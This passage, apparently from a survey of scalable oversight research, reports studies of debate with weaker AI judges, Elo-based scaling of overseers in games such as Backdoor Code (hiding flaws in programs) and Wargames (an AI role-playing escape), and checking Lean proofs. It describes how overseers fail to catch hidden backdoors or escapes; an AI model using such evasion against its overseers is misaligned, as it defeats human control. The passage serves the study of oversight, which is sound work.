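Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions with two possible answers from each set. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each question for three rounds, and one of four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, was the judge. In three sets, the debaters could read and quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program confirmed for the judge that each quotation was genuine. Five sets, covering subjects such as mathematics,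 logic and science, had no article. The last set combined text with images.

The next table compares debate with having the judge answer alone, without the article.

| Judge | Hidden article | No article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, there was no clear difference either (*p* = 0.11). Debate therefore helped mainly when the debaters could pass on information that the judge lacked, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did better when given the article itself than when given a debate about it.

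One reason for the poor results without an article is that the judge can fail to recognise a good objection even when a debater presents it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

Debate beat a simpler arrangement called consultancy, in which one strong model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. When the strong model could choose its side, it picked the right answer 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. The judge in consultancy was equally convinced whether that choice was right or wrong. With debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected more of the right ones.

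In that study, neither the debaters nor the judges were trained for their roles. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, which trained a solver and critic together, found a more stable benefit on mathematics tasks where no text was hidden.

### How much oversight greater ability buys

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how fast a model gets better at overseeing others as its general ability rises. They compared debate with three other games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent. They measured skill in Elo points, the system used to rate chess players. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

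1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A player who is 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time.

Each model has a general rating, taken from people's votes in Chatbot Arena, and a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues expected the role rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rise in a straight line as the general rating increases, and level off once there is nothing left to improve. In a simple counting game with a known best strategy, the models' ratings roughly followed this pattern.

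The slope of the line shows how much an overseer's rating in the oversight game rises for each point it gains in general ability. Suppose an overseer is evenly matched with its opponent and then gains 100 points in general ability. If the slope is 0.5, its game rating rises by 50 points and it wins 57% of the time. If the slope is 2, its game rating rises by 200 points and it wins 76% of the time.

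The four games had very different slopes. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often oversight would succeed when the opponent starts 400 general points above the overseer.

| Game | The overseer's job | As general ability rises | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | The judge improves; the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
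| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The overseer hardly improves; the opponent improves fast | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The overseer improves; the opponent hardly does | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. The researchers calculated the rates from the fitted lines, using the number of steps that gave the best chance of success, and did not test a chain of models.

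Debate's high success rate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. A favourable slope doesn't guarantee a high success rate either. In Wargames, greater ability helps the overseer and hardly helps the opponent, but the overseer starts so far behind that its success rate is still the lowest of the four games.

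Results also varied within debate. The judge's rating rose with general ability on questions about popular misconceptions, long stories and logic, but stayed mostly flat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. In Backdoor Code, the opponent's rating rose steeply with general ability because of programming skill. Stronger models more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect.

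The models date from early 2025 or before and were instructed to play a role, so their success rates shouldn't be read as forecasts for real systems. The difference between the slopes is more useful, since it means a stronger overseer can help a lot in one task and hardly at all in another.

### Proofs that a program can check

Chandra and colleagues note that by October 2026, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics. When a model writes a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a program with no general ability can check it, no matter how long the proof is or how capable the model is.

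This is possible because a proof in Lean spells out every step, and the checker applies fixed rules to decide whether each one follows from what came before. It doesn't have to understand the idea behind the proof or be able to find a proof itself. It rejects a false step however fluently it is written, whereas Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's plausible mistake about prime numbers even though Qwen could solve the problem.

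Changing the form of an answer can also help with less formal work. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways. Chandra and colleagues therefore considered using an AI judge to compare solvers' formulas with the reference, but decided that this would add another source of error. Instead, they gave the solvers specific values to put into the formula and compared the resulting numbers. This tests only the final answer and relies on the reference being right. A Lean proof needs no reference answer, because its steps establish the result.

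Many of the jobs that developers give to AI judges, such as assessing medical advice or a summary, have no agreed rules for deciding whether each step is right. Even in mathematics, the checker establishes only that the proof supports the theorem as written in Lean. People still have to confirm that this formal statement means the same as the original problem, but they can do that by reading only the statement and the definitions it uses.
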